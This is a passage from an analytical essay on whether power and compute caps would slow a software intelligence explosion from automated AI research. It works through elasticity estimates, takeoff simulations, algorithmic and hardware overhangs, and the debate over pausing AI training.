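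If ρ = −0.2 and *K* stays at 1, then as *L* grows without limit, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and the pace approaches (½)^(−5) = 32. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could therefore make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
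| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

A ceiling of 32 still allows a large acceleration, although ideas get harder to find. In the earlier worked example, β is about 1, so each doubling of software quality halves the pace of progress. Software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. If unlimited researchers arrived at once, the first doubling would take about six days, the second 12 and the third 25. After about six months, software would be 32 times as good, a gain that would take almost two years at today's pace. By then progress would have slowed to today's pace, and it would keep slowing.

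With ρ = −0.4, the same calculation ends once software is 5.7 times as good. Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes, had similarly predicted that a software explosion would stop after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. They took a σ of 0.7 from a 2014 study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson couldn't tell where they got the tenfold figure, but it fits a β of about 1.

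Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from factories, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. He also thinks the estimates imply ceilings that are too low. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and so expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0.

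These are good reasons to distrust the factory numbers, but they don't provide better estimates. The ceiling is also hard to measure because, near today's mix of inputs, the formula gives similar results whatever the ceiling is. If a company lost nine-tenths of its experiment compute, research would slow by a factor of 3.2 with ρ at 0, 3.6 with ρ at −0.2 and 4.1 with ρ at −0.4. An experiment that randomly assigned compute budgets could therefore hardly distinguish a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling unless the budgets differed enormously.

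### What AI companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ based on data from AI companies. σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. The paper uses 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so a company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have bought much more compute per employee.

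One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. If so, compute wouldn't stop a software explosion, and whether one happens would depend on the usual condition, *r* above 1.

Their second model measures experiments against the size of the largest models, because a test may be informative only if it is reasonably close in size to a frontier training run:

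*frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute*

Here *x* accounts for extrapolation from small experiments to frontier runs. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run, *x* is 1,000. Over the period, frontier experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies didn't shift towards labour. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs labour and frontier experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then set one off.

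| Data used | σ, compute | σ, frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. The second model looks more stable, and they point out that training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first model had been right.

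The second model also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second regression uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, so the same numbers appear on both sides, which probably explains most of its near-perfect fit. In effect, the regression shows that companies with a given amount of training compute employed about the same number of people whether labour was relatively cheap or expensive. Fast-growing companies that hire as quickly as they can might do this whatever the value of σ.

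### If the largest training runs stop growing

Whitfill and Wu don't consider a power cap, but their second equation can be applied to one. While hardware grows, the compute needed for each frontier experiment grows with it, so the number a company can run each year stays about the same. Under a cap, the largest run stops growing, and so does an experiment that uses 1% as many operations. The company can therefore run about as many frontier experiments each year as before, and the cap may not cause the severe shortage it seems to.

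If σ were near zero, a constant number of experiments still couldn't support an explosion. Better software wouldn't reduce the compute each experiment needed as long as the company used it to train more capable models.

The company could instead make its largest runs smaller. Suppose final training runs take a quarter of its research compute and experiments take the rest. Halving the final runs would raise experiments' share from 75% to 87.5% and halve the size of each experiment, so the company could run 2.3 times as many. Training efficiency would have to double to make up for the smaller runs.

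It could also repeat this with every software gain, training models of the same quality with less and less compute. Davidson makes a version of this argument. Each doubling of efficiency would let the company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. In the CES formula, output doubles when both inputs double, whatever σ is, so the fixed-proportions problem would disappear and *r* above 1 would again be enough. But all this research would be about models no better than today's. At some point the company would have to use its accumulated efficiency to train a more capable model, and its methods might not work as well there.

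The fixed-proportions model also fits the past poorly. If extra researchers added nothing, steady software improvement would have required that ideas weren't getting harder to find, but most other evidence suggests they were. Perhaps labour replaces experiments better than the model implies, or researchers learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. Much of the progress may also have come from the growth of training runs, and a power cap would stop that growth.

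### Algorithms that pay off at scale

The best-studied example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds, with about 2 to 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

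Extending the two trends to larger models gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels, even without the improvements made after its invention. This more than fourfold increase came entirely from developers using more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The transformer contributed a 352-fold gain, and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data contributed 3.7-fold. Both gains depend on scale. All the other improvements they counted contributed only 2.6-fold combined, so the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

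Under a power cap, the transformer's advantage would grow only as chips became more efficient, and the company would need new ideas to make up for the slower growth. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, including energy shortages, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits could also make good algorithms harder to find, since some may look useless or even harmful in small tests.

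The 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the estimate for 2023 applies to runs about 100,000 times as large, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. In its newsletter, Epoch AI also offers a rival explanation, that much of the measured progress came from better training data. This would explain why models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data might keep helping at a fixed scale, although its benefits could depend on scale too.

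In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r* and, he says, "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of *r* for language models would fall from 1.9 to 0.95, without accounting for a shortage of experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent algorithms can support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

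Even so, forecasts from the two sides overlap. Davidson's compute note gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. The Epoch AI newsletter, whose author expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress of the same size.

### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers invented many of today's methods on modest hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 methods used to train the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute reported in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 GPUs, which together draw 5.6 kilowatts. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, trained all its models on one machine with eight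 P100s, a much older GPU.

A method can help mostly at large scale even though its inventors found it at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and could see that the two designs improved at different rates as they grew. AI researchers could screen new designs the same way and save large tests for the ones that improve fastest with size.

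Small experiments won't find every improvement. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. In 2019 its inventors tested it mostly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, so its value wasn't obvious until models got larger. His own team combined three methods that work at any scale and got a gain of about 3.5-fold on a model with 165 million parameters. He estimates that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. But he thinks leading companies can find scale-dependent methods with mid-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, without constantly running frontier-scale training.

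Barnett finds that the compute used to develop published methods grew about 2.5-fold a year. He projects that by 2028 the median new method will take 10²⁴ operations on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, or roughly 12 days at full speed. A site with 400 megawatts at its GPUs could run about 570 such projects at once if it did nothing else. The largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so experiments have been getting smaller relative to them, which suggests that researchers have become better at extrapolating from small experiments to large runs.

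Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in papers. He left out failed attempts, most of the later work of checking methods at scale, and anything companies kept secret. Of these omissions, the failed attempts matter most for automated research, because a large population of AI researchers could produce far more ideas than it could test.

Choosing better experiments would help with that. Davidson expects AI researchers to design tests more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Prime Intellect's test on identical GPUs supports him, but even the best model slowed sharply after a day, so careful experimenting may raise the limit without removing it. He also argues that research needs only one route that doesn't depend on heavy experiments, such as better scaffolding for existing models, whereas in the CES formula every input is essential. One of his more extreme examples is that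 unlimited AI researchers could, in principle, work through an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This fails under a power cap because their thinking runs on the same chips and would use vastly more power than the experiment.

James Tillman and Davidson return to these questions in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (18 November 2026). They discuss what scale-dependent algorithms mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets, and the case for making AI companies publish the data that could settle the matter. The most useful data would be how often methods that work in small tests also work at the frontier, and whether that rate has improved. Every large developer presumably has records of this.

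### Data

Researchers could also run short of data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills that people learn through experience and seldom write down. AI companies would have to collect examples of those skills, which could stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits how fast it can make them.

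Davidson replies in his data article that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Davidson still expects two slowdowns. AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, and no such material will exist for methods that AI invents. Improving data will also get harder once it is better than anything human experts can produce. He thinks each slowdown would lengthen every step of the loop by roughly the same proportion, so later steps would still be shorter than earlier ones. He would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an explosion.

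That reply works only if the handicap stays constant, and Davidson has no measurements showing that it would. A power cap could make the handicap grow, because AI systems would have to produce the better data by thinking for longer or attempting tasks many times. Transformer reports guesses that generating data already takes around 20% of AI companies' compute, so a capped company that needed more data would have to take power from its automated researchers or their experiments.

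## How a power ceiling changes takeoff models

One equation can combine the limits on automated researchers and their experiments with the slow gains from newer chips. Let *C* be a company's total compute, split in fixed shares between running AI researchers and running their experiments, and suppose that AI does all the research. The AI workforce is then proportional to *A·C*, because better software and more compute both allow more researchers. The growth equation becomes

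*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × [C^α × (A·C)^(1−α)]^λ*

Here α is the weight of experiments in research, not Tadepalli's share of automated tasks. The two powers of *C* in the bracket multiply to *C* itself, so dividing both sides by *A* gives

*growth rate of software = C^λ ÷ A^(β − λ(1−α))*

If *C* stays constant, the growth rate rises with *A* only when λ(1−α) is above β. When α is 0, experiment compute has no effect and the condition reduces to the earlier one, that *r* is above 1. When α is 1, only experiment compute drives progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, and no explosion is possible.

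Below the threshold, better software slows further progress unless compute keeps growing. The growth rate settles down when the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. The top grows at λ·g_C and the bottom at (β − λ(1−α))·g_A, where g_C and g_A are the logarithmic growth rates of compute and software. Setting these equal gives

*g_A = λ·g_C ÷ (β − λ(1−α))*

Long-run software growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. Full automation doesn't break this link, because the automated researchers run on the same chips.

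### When returns are low

If λ = 1, β = 2 and α = 2/3, then λ(1−α) is 1/3, well below β, and g_A is 0.6 times g_C. If compute grows fourfold a year, software improves by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3, each year. If a power cap means that compute can grow only through better chips, and it grows 1.4-fold a year, software improves about 1.2-fold a year. Its doubling time rises from ten months to almost three and a half years.

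Software progress slows gradually to the lower rate. If the cap arrives when software is improving 2.3-fold a year, the software improves about 1.8-fold in the first year under the cap. Over five years it becomes about six times as good, compared with 64 times without the cap.

These values are probably too pessimistic. With compute growing fourfold a year and human staff 2.3-fold, they imply that software recently improved about 1.8-fold a year, but published estimates start at about threefold. Lowering β to 1.05 fits the threefold figure. With that value, fully automated research would improve software about sevenfold a year without a power cap and 1.6-fold with one. The capped pace is slower than the pace human researchers recently achieved while their supply of chips was growing.

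The cap reduces software's logarithmic growth rate to about a quarter of its uncapped value in both cases. That fraction is ln 1.4 ÷ ln 4, so it is the same for any λ, β and α below the threshold.

### When returns are high

If λ = 1.5, β = 0.8 and α = 1/3, then λ(1−α) is 1, which is above 0.8, so the loop accelerates even if compute is frozen, though more compute would still speed it up. With compute fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.2, and each doubling of software takes about 87% as long as the one before.

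| Growth in compute | Long-run software growth, low returns (β = 2) | Months to a tenfold pace, high returns, starting at one doubling every 4.5 months | Same, starting at one doubling a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold a year | 2.3-fold a year | 8 | 4.0 |
| 1.4-fold a year (better chips only) | 1.2-fold a year | 17 | 5.6 |
| None | slows towards zero | 29 | 6.5 |

A cap matters most when returns to software research are low, because it then permanently sets the pace of software progress. When returns are high, it only delays the acceleration, though the delay can still be long if the feedback loop starts slowly. If software is already doubling every month when AI takes over the research, the delay is less than two months, since chips can't improve much in so short a time.

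All these figures ignore the limits on software and on the length of training runs, so the high-returns column shows only how sensitive the model is to compute.

### Years of progress in one year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated a loop on fixed hardware in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The simulation uses the same kind of growth equation, with equal weights for labour and experiments. At the median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, λ(1−α) is 0.3, just above the threshold.

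Three parameters drive the results.

| Parameter | Range | Median | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Researchers' estimates, a simple growth model |
| Returns to research with compute fixed | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | The adjusted computer-vision estimate described earlier |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress | 11 years | Comparison with human learning |

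The last row is the most speculative. Davidson and Houlden guessed that AI training would have to become 100 to a million times more efficient to match human learning, and could then improve by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion, partly because people see very little data. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in perhaps a billion data points in 30 years, whereas the usual rule for language models is about 20 tokens per parameter. In the simulation, the returns fall steadily to zero as software nears its limit.

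They drew values at random from these ranges and ran the model many times. The probabilities below are for overall AI progress, measured in years at its recent pace. Software is assumed to have supplied half of that progress, so three years of it takes six years' worth of software gains.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

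Forethought rounds these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Software has recently doubled every three months in Forethought's units, which count gains in ability as well as running efficiency. At the median values, an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. The returns fall below 1 after about 15 doublings, in the fifth month, and progress then begins to slow. By the end of the year software has doubled about 35 times, equal to a little over four years of recent AI progress.

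Better chips would add little to this. If compute grew 1.4-fold over the year, the combined equation predicts that software progress would be about 22% faster at the end of the year. The extra compute would also improve AI directly, by about as much as two months of recent progress. A company with a young fleet, whose compute grows only 8% in the first year, would gain less.

The cap could matter much more by reducing the initial speed-up. Forethought's growth model multiplies the pace by 2.8 (30^0.3) for the extra copies and by 5.5 (30^0.5) for their speed, or about 15 in total. But at 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, running at 30 times human speed requires more than 500 tokens a second, slightly faster than SemiAnalysis's best result for GLM-5.

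A capped company might therefore run 900 copies of each researcher at human speed instead, which would make progress about 7.7 times as fast. For 1,000 researchers, the 900,000 copies would need between one and nearly ten gigawatts to run around the clock at the efficiency estimated earlier for current agents. With a tenth as many copies, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast.

Halving the initial speed-up doubles the time the whole explosion takes. If the initial speed-up were four times instead of eight, the median case would deliver about two and a half years of progress in the first year, below the three-year mark. Forethought's simulation already holds compute constant, but it assumes the first large workforce is available, so a power cap could still change its answer noticeably.

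### Models in which AI chooses better experiments

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, puts less weight on the number of researchers. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides takeoff into three stages. AI first automates all coding at a company. It then matches the best human researchers at *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The model defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best people's lead over the median professional.

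Better coding matters less and less in this model, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. A fast takeoff usually requires a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research productivity come faster than the last. Whether that happens depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find. It happens in 38% of simulations with the parameters preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In his median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

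Taste isn't in the combined equation, but it is easy to add. Suppose each doubling of software makes an average experiment 2^τ (tau) times as useful. The threshold with compute frozen becomes

*λ × (1 − α + α·τ) > β*

In the fitted case, with λ = 1, β = 1.05 and α = 2/3, τ has to be above about 1.08, meaning each doubling of software would have to make experiments a little more than twice as useful. Nobody has measured τ at an AI company, but Prime Intellect found that stronger models got far more from identical GPUs, so τ is probably above zero.

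A power cap would mostly affect the slower simulations. The earlier *AI 2027* model held compute constant, and its takeoffs tended to be either very fast or very slow. The AI Futures Project finds fewer of both extremes in its new model because compute keeps growing. In some simulations, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and companies reach superintelligence only when they get more compute. Under a power cap that allowed better chips, those companies would have to wait for the chips, and the results would move back towards the earlier split between very fast and very slow takeoffs. Simulations with a taste-only singularity would change much less.

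Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year, and a 43% chance within three. His own forecasts are higher: 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure partly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. A power cap would undo some of that increase, since a company can't run extra chips without extra power. His other reason, that companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, would still apply.

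### Loops that include hardware and the economy

Chip research can also sustain a feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive. Better chips, for example, speed up software research. An economic loop reinforces this technological one because higher output funds more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if each is too weak alone.

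In a simulation they call simple, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

A power cap would weaken the economic loop in particular. Extra revenue could still pay for researchers and earlier chip replacement, but not for more power. The technological loop would still work, because better chip designs raise computation per watt.

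The combined equation shows how two weak loops could reinforce each other at constant power. Let *h* be the number of times computation per watt doubles for each doubling of chip research. Suppose AI does all the chip research too, with no other input. The research workforce grows at g_A + g_C, so in the long run

*g_C = h × (g_A + g_C), which gives g_C = g_A × h ÷ (1 − h)*

In the low-returns case, software grows 0.6 times as fast as compute. The two loops then amplify each other if 0.6 × *h* ÷ (1 − *h*) is above 1, so *h* must be above 0.625. In the fitted case, *h* must be above about 0.42. Neither software research nor chip research would accelerate alone, but together they would, without additional power.

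Under a power cap, compute would grow mainly through gains in chip efficiency. These gains would take years, and the CMOS limit leaves room for perhaps seven doublings of computation per watt. Over six years, fourfold annual growth increases compute about 4,000-fold, while 1.4-fold annual growth from chip efficiency increases it less than eightfold. A singularity within six years would therefore be much harder to reach under a cap unless AI made chips improve far faster than they do now.

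### A cap before full automation

A power cap that arrives before AI can do all the research delays full automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. In most of its simulations, AI is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. But these forecasts assume that compute keeps growing at current rates, so they don't apply once a power cap slows that growth.

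The fitted case gives an estimate of the delay. Suppose full automation requires a hundredfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by software efficiency. With compute growing fourfold a year and staff 2.3-fold, that takes a little under two years. If better chips are the only source of new compute from the start, it takes nearly five years. This generously assumes that staff keep growing at the same rate, which would mean a fiftyfold increase. With no growth in staff, it would take about six years. AI that automates part of the research along the way would shorten all of these times.

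The capped company would reach full automation later, and in the fitted case its software would then improve about a fifth as fast as the uncapped company's. Both companies have the same number of AI researchers when they reach full automation, because *A·C* is the same. But the capped company has only about two-fifths as much compute for experiments, and it has already used up more of the easy software improvements.

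The AI Futures Project found a smaller effect from a milder slowdown. When it lowered its projections for compute and staff at the leading company, its forecast for full automation of coding moved back by about a year. In its model, later automation tends to go with slower takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, doubts this because he expects a very large stock of compute to build up during a long wait. A power cap would prevent most of that build-up, so his objection applies less when power causes the wait.

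### A cap during or after automation

Forethought also simulated a gradual transition, in which AI's contribution to research grows over five years as compute doubles 12 times. Compute then stops growing. This version gives a 59% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year. The chance of ten years' progress is higher than in the main model, probably because Davidson and Houlden also assumed higher returns and more room for improvement. They had lowered both in the main model to allow for progress made before full automation.

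If compute hit the power cap halfway through those five years, AI would by then have about half its eventual effect on the pace of research. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, compute would then double about once every two years instead of 2.4 times a year. The remaining half of the transition would take about 12 years instead of two and a half. Software gains would shorten that, but this version of the model assumes that only compute drives the transition.

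If the cap arrives after full automation, the loop is already producing rapid software progress, which would slow over several years. In the fitted case, software that was improving sevenfold a year would improve about 3.9-fold in the first capped year, 2.4-fold in the second and twofold in the third. A takeoff that lasted only months would be mostly over before the cap had its full effect.

The size of the fleet at that point also matters. Below the threshold, the fitted values imply that a company capped at four gigawatts would eventually have software about seven times as good as a similar company capped at one gigawatt. But both companies' software would improve at the same rate, because that rate depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much there is.

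## Whether a power shortage stores up progress for later

A power cap can end when a grid connection comes through after years of waiting or a government lifts its limit. A company that had spent the shortage improving its software would then have better methods and several times as much electricity, which together might produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### Two kinds of overhang

An *algorithmic overhang* is software progress, made during a hardware shortage, that a company can fully exploit only when it runs more hardware. A *hardware overhang* is the opposite. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes it as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time anyone develops the software. Many such systems would probably appear soon after the first.

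Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. A company with a valuable enough model could rent some of the rest, even if those computers were already in use.

Writers use these terms loosely. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests another meaning, in which someone invents an algorithm good enough for human-level AI before anyone has scaled training runs to the largest possible size.

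### Why most software gains don't wait

Companies use most software gains immediately to train better models on the chips they already have. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies end up putting all the savings from better algorithms into smarter models. More power later multiplies these gains, which are already visible in the models trained during the shortage.

Suppose a company's software becomes three times as efficient every year while a cap holds its power at one gigawatt. After two years its power rises to five gigawatts overnight. If chips don't improve, its effective compute (software efficiency times compute) goes from 1 to 3 × 3 = 9 during the shortage, and to 9 × 5 = 45 when the power arrives.

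That is 45 times the starting level, but the jump at the end is only fivefold, the same as the rise in power, and would be at any rate of software progress. Epoch AI's best guess for that rate, counting all training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At tenfold, the company would go from 100 to 500.

A second hypothetical company had no shortage. Its power grew steadily from one to five gigawatts over the same two years, or 2.2-fold a year, close to the recent trend for the largest training runs. Its effective compute was 6.7 after one year and 45 after two. The first company was about ten months behind the second the day before its power arrived, and level with it the day after.

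The company that waited benefits slightly from better chips. If chips do 40% more computation per watt each year, neither company replaces its original chips, and both buy once a year, the first would end up with about 8% more compute. It would have filled all four new gigawatts with the latest chips, while the second would have bought some of its hardware a year earlier.

### When the delayed path catches up and when it overshoots

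The comparison depends on two ratios:

*delayed path ÷ steady path = (software with the shortage ÷ software without it) × (power after the release ÷ power on the steady path)*

If both ratios are 1, the delayed company merely catches up. It overshoots only if the shortage made its software better than it would otherwise have been, or if it ends up with more power than it would have had without the shortage.

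| Case | Software after two years | Power | Effective compute | Compared with no shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shortage | 9 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| Shortage, software keeps its pace | 9 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| Shortage slows software research | 3.7 | 5 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Half the software gain fails at larger scale | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Scarcity speeds software up to fourfold a year | 16 | 5 | 80 | 1.8 |
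| Power rises eightfold after the shortage | 9 | 8 | 72 | 1.6 |

The third row assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that only experiment compute drives software research. With λ at 1 and β at about 0.73, software triples each year on the steady path. If compute is frozen, the same values give only a 3.7-fold gain in two years.

The delayed company's software would then improve quickly, at first at a rate of eightfold a year, because the company had used up fewer of the easy ideas. If both companies' power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, its software would be 28% behind the steady company's a year after the release and 13% behind after two. Whitfill and colleagues similarly expect that while compute grows fast, the gap between software's growth rate and its long-run rate halves in a matter of months. The delayed company would never overtake the other, and if ideas didn't get harder to find,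 it wouldn't even narrow the gap.

Scarcity would have to improve research for better software to cause overshooting. A commenter on the forum copy of *Cruxes for overhang* argues that it might, because researchers who expect no more compute would look for different improvements from those who expect twice as much. Some of the improvements found under scarcity might also work better at scale. The article's author doubts this, since AI companies already have every reason to look for such methods.

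Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, agrees with the commenter, but his evidence is that companies have had to focus, as when OpenAI closed its video app Sora to free up compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls the popular story about unusually efficient Chinese developers exaggerated, because American companies have also been cutting the cost of a given ability tenfold a year. The fourfold row in the table is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that scarcity has this effect.

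### What a company could store

Methods that help only at large scale are the clearest case of an algorithmic overhang. In the transformer experiments described earlier, the advantage over an LSTM grew so quickly with compute that a fivefold rise would nearly double it. If a method found during a power shortage and saved for later had an advantage that grew at the same rate, a fivefold rise in compute would have the effect of a nearly tenfold one.

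This wouldn't make the delayed company overshoot, because the steady company could use the same method while it grew. The delayed company might not have the method, since its small tests could have missed it.

Untested ideas could also pile up. If AI researchers proposed three times as many experiments as a company could run, a two-year shortage would leave a backlog equal to four years of experiments at the capped rate. If the company then got five times the power, clearing the backlog would take almost ten months, even if it tested nothing new. The backlog would contain mostly weaker ideas, since a sensible company tests the most promising ones first.

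Chips without power are the most tangible form of stored progress. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast with Sam Altman that his problem was a shortage of power, not of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, he said that Microsoft had GPUs in stock that it couldn't power. He blamed a lack of "warm shells", which are empty data centre buildings that already have power and other infrastructure (Techzine's *Satya Nadella*). Finished buildings can also sit unused. Fortune (2025) reported that data centres in Santa Clara stood empty because the grid couldn't supply them.

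Evidence from 2026 suggests that any stockpile of chips waiting for power is small. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that access to GPUs was still a bottleneck, even for NVIDIA's own research teams. Second Thoughts reported in May that rental prices for four-year-old H100s had begun to rise sharply, because there was enough demand to use every available chip. If power were the tighter limit, companies would be retiring H100s to make room for more efficient chips. Companies with many idle chips would also have had good reason to sell them to someone with power.

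Storing chips is a poor strategy anyway. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, a chip bought at the start of a two-year shortage does only about half as much computation per watt as a new one at the end. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella doesn't want to buy too many chips of one generation, according to Wccftech.

Companies can save money more easily than they can stockpile chips. But filling four new gigawatts would take about 1.25 million Rubin GPUs and cost roughly $39 billion a year at the ownership cost given earlier, and chip makers may not have that many to sell. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use 69% of the world's memory-chip production in 2027. In *What if we run out of capacity*, the investor Tunguz quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as saying in February 2026 that there would be "no relief until 2028."

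A capped company could instead spend the money on research. METR predicted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that extra investment in algorithms would partly make up for slower growth in compute. That would improve the company's software during the shortage, so little of the benefit would be left for when the shortage ends.

### The debate over pausing AI training

People in AI safety argued about overhangs years before power became a worry, mostly over proposals to pause training larger models. The case against a pause is that chips would keep improving while it lasted. When it ended, developers could suddenly train far larger models, and safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of ability than if progress had been steady. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and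 Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Altman used this argument in 2023 to justify moving fast.

One commenter on the forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated how much the largest training run would grow after a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good, would give a factor of 64, better algorithms another 64, and growing budgets 8. Together, these would increase the run's effective compute by a factor of about 32,000.

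That overstates the jump. If the pause only limited the size of training runs, developers would use the better algorithms in runs of the permitted size, which leaves a jump of 64 × 8 = 512. Much of that jump would also have happened without a pause. Under a power cap, the hardware factor would be much smaller, because chips that improve 40% a year give a factor of 2.7 over three years.

The 2023 post argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives AI progress. Chip makers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the steps missed during the pause would have to happen one after another, so using up the overhang might take developers about as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. Commenters replied that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs. Chip makers would still sell to gamers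 and to companies running existing models, and research would continue.

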